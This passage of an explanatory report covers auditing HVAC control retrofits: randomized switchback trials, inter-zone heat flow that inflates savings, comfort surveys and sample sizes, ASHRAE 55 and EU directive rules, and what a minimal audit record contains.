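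Only 9% of the papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed give an uncertainty range for their results. They also warn that researchers who simulate the old controller have to tune the model by hand and may unconsciously make the old controller look worse. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reviews a smaller set of home trials, in which whole-building cost savings averaged 15% against measured baselines and 26% against simulated ones.

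### Switching controllers at random

A before-and-after comparison also fails when something other than the weather changes. If a tenant moves half its staff out in March, last year's formula will count the energy saved by lower occupancy as savings from the new controller. However, control software is easier to audit than new windows because an operator can switch it off again.

The Center for the Built Environment's *Novel M&V* (2024) describes a trial in Chicago in which researchers chose the old or the new control strategy at random for each period, so that staff changes, cold snaps and broken pumps were about equally likely to affect either one. They checked the results as they came in and stopped the trial when the results met criteria fixed in advance. Without such criteria, someone could stop the trial on the day the saving happened to look largest.

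*Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tested random switching between control strategies on two years of energy data from 639 commercial buildings. The researchers calculated the effect of a hypothetical change to the cooling system, so they knew the true saving. Random switching improved the accuracy of the estimated saving by a median of 74% over the conventional method, and typically took 36 weeks instead of 104.

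Heat stored in walls and floors can distort the comparison when a building switches often between controllers. Suppose the old controller really uses 100 kWh a day and the new one 90 kWh, but the new one lets the floor cool and the old one must then reheat it, which shifts 5 kWh from one day to the next. If the controllers alternate daily, the meter reads 105 and 85 kWh, and a 10% saving looks like 19%. With weekly blocks it looks like 11%, and leaving out the first day of each block removes the error.

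Under the model in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), the error of a simple comparison of averages falls no faster than the cube root of the trial's length grows, so halving the error requires a trial at least eight times as long. With a corrected estimate, the trial needs to be only a little more than four times as long.

Making blocks longer leaves fewer to compare. For trials with few blocks, *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) proposes combining neighbouring blocks into sections. The analyst keeps the sections that ran one controller throughout, drops the start of each, and checks how often randomly reassigning the controllers would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If a coin toss decides the controller for each of four sections, there are 16 possible assignments, including the real one, so this proportion cannot fall below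 one in 16. With six sections, the minimum is one in 64.

The length of the trial also depends on how much energy use varies. If daily use typically varies by 15% after the weather correction, the trial needs about 35 days under each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving. (This and later sample sizes use the common 5% significance level.) Khabbazi and colleagues recommend at least seven days and ideally a month or more, but even a month would be too short in this building.

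Random switching can test comfort as well as energy use. Occupants can know that a trial is under way without knowing which setting is in use that week, as in the trial that varied outdoor air in four offices. Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*, proposed measuring both energy and comfort and testing whether the differences between schemes are larger than changes in weather and occupancy could explain.

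### Heat from the room next door

Even a well-randomised trial gives the wrong saving if the auditor counts only the rooms that the new controller runs. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Arash Khabbazi and Kevin Kircher calculate the size of this error, using the example of a simulated Indiana building with a heat pump during five very cold days in December 2022. The new controller runs Zone 1, a quarter of the floor area, while ordinary controls hold Zone 2 at a constant temperature. The new controller may let Zone 1 drift from its usual temperature by 1 °C while people are at home and awake, and by 2 °C at other times. It keeps Zone 1 at the lowest permitted temperature for most of the five days.

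For each degree that Zone 1 cools, it loses 45 W less heat to the outdoors and gains 90 W more from Zone 2. Its heating therefore falls by 135 W, but Zone 2's heating has to rise by 90 W to replace the heat it loses. The building as a whole saves only 45 W, a third of the saving shown on Zone 1's meter.

| Heating cost over five days | Old controller | New controller in Zone 1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
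| Zone 1 | $10.17 | $8.34 | $1.83 (18%) |
| Zone 2 | $30.49 | $31.70 | −$1.21 (−4%) |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | $0.62 (1.5%) |

A trial that reported only Zone 1 would show a saving of 18%. Even the real saving of 62 cents came almost entirely from keeping Zone 1 cooler, because the heat pump in the model is equally efficient under both controllers.

Khabbazi and Kircher prove a general version of this result. When energy prices change slowly, the overestimate divided by the real saving equals the heat flow per degree to the neighbouring rooms divided by the heat flow per degree to the outdoors. In a square room with a perfectly insulated floor and ceiling, and outside walls that insulate twice as well as its inside walls, the real saving is 60% of the apparent saving if the room has three outside walls, 33% if it has two and 14% if it has one. If the room has no outside walls,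 none of the apparent saving is real.

In the review by Khabbazi and colleagues, 46 of the 80 papers on commercial buildings covered only part of a building and ignored this heat flow. Researchers had known about the problem since the early 1990s, and in 2002 one team dealt with it by extending its controller to the whole building.

That is still the simplest solution. Otherwise, an auditor can estimate the real saving from room temperatures under the two controllers and the heat flow per degree through each wall, without estimating the old controller's energy use. In the two-zone case with slowly changing prices, the real saving is

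heat flow per degree to the outdoors × price of heat × temperature reduction

added up over the trial. The heat flows are hard to measure accurately, the method doesn't work for charges based on peak demand, and Khabbazi and Kircher have yet to test it in a real building. It also gives a controller no credit for running the equipment more efficiently, because only temperature differences enter the formula.

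The proof assumes that the neighbouring rooms stay at their usual temperature. If their radiators are already fully open, those rooms will get colder, so the auditor should also measure comfort in rooms that the new controller doesn't run.

### Sensors, surveys and logs

Independent sensors at desks can show whether the wall sensor represents the room. Their readings should not go to the controller, so that they remain a held-out measure. Their main bias comes from placement. A sensor beside a laptop or in the sun reads too warm, and one under a desk may read too cold. A fixed error matters less when the same sensor is used to compare two controllers, because the error cancels out.

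A useful survey takes a few seconds, arrives at random times during the working day, and asks whether people want to be warmer or cooler and whether the air feels stale. People who want a change are more likely to reply, and replies usually decline as people tire of the prompts. The auditor should therefore publish the response rate under each controller and follow up with some of the people who didn't answer.

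Complaint logs cost almost nothing, but they overrepresent people who are confident enough to complain and know whom to contact. They also contain too few events to show small changes. If occupants made 10 complaints in a month under the old controller and 15 in the next month under the new one, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase over periods of equal length, an audit needs about 80 complaints under the old controller. Override logs are more detailed, but they allow a fair comparison only if access to the thermostat stays the same throughout the trial.

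### How many answers are enough

Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of dissatisfied people from *p*₁ to *p*₂. If each person answers once, and different people experience the two controllers, the number needed under each is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Rise in dissatisfaction | People needed under each controller |
|---|---|
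| From 20% to 25% | 1,090 |
| From 20% to 30% | 290 |
| From 20% to 40% | 80 |

Few buildings have enough occupants for the first row. The required number of people falls sharply if the same people experience both controllers, because each person's general tendency to feel cold then cancels out. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, about 20 people who each answer ten times under each controller can replace the 290 in the second row. This assumes that they react similarly and that their answers come from enough different days, since answers all given on one cold morning would mostly reflect the conditions that morning.

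A finding of "no significant difference" from a small survey is little evidence that comfort was unaffected. With 30 one-off answers under each controller and 20% dissatisfied both times, the true difference could be as large as 20 percentage points in either direction. To claim that comfort did not suffer, evaluators should state the largest acceptable rise in dissatisfaction before the survey, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

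The results also need to be split by room, time of day and group, such as older people or those who sit by the windows. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% among older people takes as many older people as the table gives for all occupants. Splitting also creates false alarms. Ten rooms, three times of day and two groups make 60 comparisons, and about three will look significant by chance. It helps to choose a few comparisons in advance, such as the coldest room and the first hour of the morning. Groups of three or four people are best left out of published results, because colleagues could work out who said what.

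### What the rules require

ASHRAE 55 explains how to evaluate an existing building using surveys and measurements, but this part is optional unless another standard or a contract requires it. At least 35% of occupants must respond to the survey if there are more than 45, at least 15 people if there are 20 to 45, and at least 80% if there are fewer than 20. For seated people, the evaluator measures air temperature at 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1 m above the floor. Records from the building's control system should cover at least 30 days, with readings at least every 15 minutes, and its temperature sensors should be accurate to 0.5 °C.

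These minimums are low for an audit. If 35 of 100 people reply and seven are dissatisfied, the survey result is 20% dissatisfied, but the share among all 100 could be from 7% to 72%, depending on the people who didn't reply. For mechanically heated or cooled rooms, the standard uses the total number of hours in which PMV is outside ±0.5. This total has the weaknesses of both PMV and a simple count of hours.

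The European Union's 2024 buildings directive requires some monitoring of indoor environmental quality, which it defines by temperature, humidity, ventilation rate and contaminants, among other things. Member states must set "adequate" standards for it, but the directive gives no numbers. Where feasible, non-residential buildings with heating or air conditioning above 290 kW had to have automation systems by the end of 2024, and those above 70 kW have until the end of 2029. Since 29 May 2026, these systems have had to be able to monitor indoor environmental quality. New non-residential buildings that meet the directive's zero-emission standard also need devices to measure and control air quality, as do existing non-residential buildings undergoing major renovation, where feasible. Member states may extend this requirement to homes.

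A system can record 1,500 ppm of CO2 every afternoon and still meet the monitoring requirement, so occupants' protection depends on the standards each country sets. *Annex 10* (2025) gives member states guidance on indoor environmental quality, and CEN's *Checklist of compliance of building automation with EPBD requirements* (2026) covers inspections. REHVA's *Model Indoor Environmental Quality regulation*, a proposal from ventilation and HVAC associations, would extend the rules by setting minimum requirements for comfort and air quality in operation as well as in design.

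The directive also gives owners, tenants and managers free access to data from their building's systems. A tenant could use this data to check a landlord's claims about comfort. An office worker whose employer is the tenant has no separate right of access.

### Who may change the weight or the band

The directive's provisions on monitoring and data access don't specify who may change a setpoint, a comfort band or a weight. The GSA's standard lease fixes the comfort band, so a supplier who widened it would put the landlord in breach. In other buildings, the supplier may be able to change the weight in a software update without telling anyone.

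Auditing the trade-off matters most when the supplier's income depends on the energy saving. Under an energy performance contract, the customer pays according to an agreed improvement in energy efficiency or another energy measure, such as money saved. ASHRAE's *Building Energy and Water Monitoring* describes verifying savings as a basis for payments. EU law defines these contracts without mentioning comfort, although the parties can add a clause on indoor temperature and ventilation.

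Without that clause, the supplier in the January office is paid for all 30 kWh, including the 20 kWh saved by keeping rooms colder. A better contract would pay for the 10 kWh saved at an equal indoor temperature and pay nothing for days when a room was outside its limits. The supplier might reasonably object that correcting unnecessary heating is part of the service. The parties can settle this by agreeing on an indoor temperature before the baseline period, as long as the office's workers have a say.

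The person who is paid from the savings should not be able to widen the band or lower the comfort weight alone. A sensible arrangement has the owner and the occupants' representatives approve the band and the weight, and lets the building operator make rooms more comfortable at short notice. Changes to health limits need approval from someone responsible for health and safety. Retraining counts as a change even if the written objective stays the same, because the new policy may behave differently.

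### A minimal audit record

In one commercial trial that Khabbazi and colleagues cite, the controller hardware cost $975 and the instruments for verifying the results, which were mostly for research, cost $7,330. A routine audit can be much cheaper because a modern control system already logs most of the data the audit needs, and a few desk sensors and a short survey supply the rest. The audit record should let an outsider recalculate both the energy saving and the discomfort. The examples below are invented for the January office.

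| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The full formula with units, and the software version | Electricity + weight × kelvin-hours outside the band, version 3.1 |
| Weight | Energy per kelvin-hour, including any automatic adjustments | 10 kWh per kelvin-hour |
| Limits | Comfort band, timetable, minimum outdoor air, health limits, and what happens when the controller can't keep them | 21–24 °C from 06:00, when the cleaner arrives; 18 °C whenever anyone may be inside; 10 L/s of outdoor air per person |
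| Changes | What changed, when and why, who asked and who approved, including retraining and moved sensors | 12 January: lower edge raised from 20 to 21 °C after a survey; owner and staff representative approved |
| Energy | Whole-building use, baseline method, and the saving with its margin of error, before and after correcting for indoor temperature | 10% saved (range 4–16%); 4% at equal indoor temperature |
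| Discomfort | Kelvin-hours and the longest cold or hot spell in each room; survey results with response rates; complaints; overrides, including refused attempts | Corner room: 12 Kh, longest spell 3 hours; 24% wanted to be warmer, 60% replied; 4 complaints; 9 overrides, none refused |
| Health | Outdoor airflow, CO2 and humidity in each room, and hours beyond the health limits | Meeting room: above 1,000 ppm for 6 hours; no room below 18 °C while occupied |
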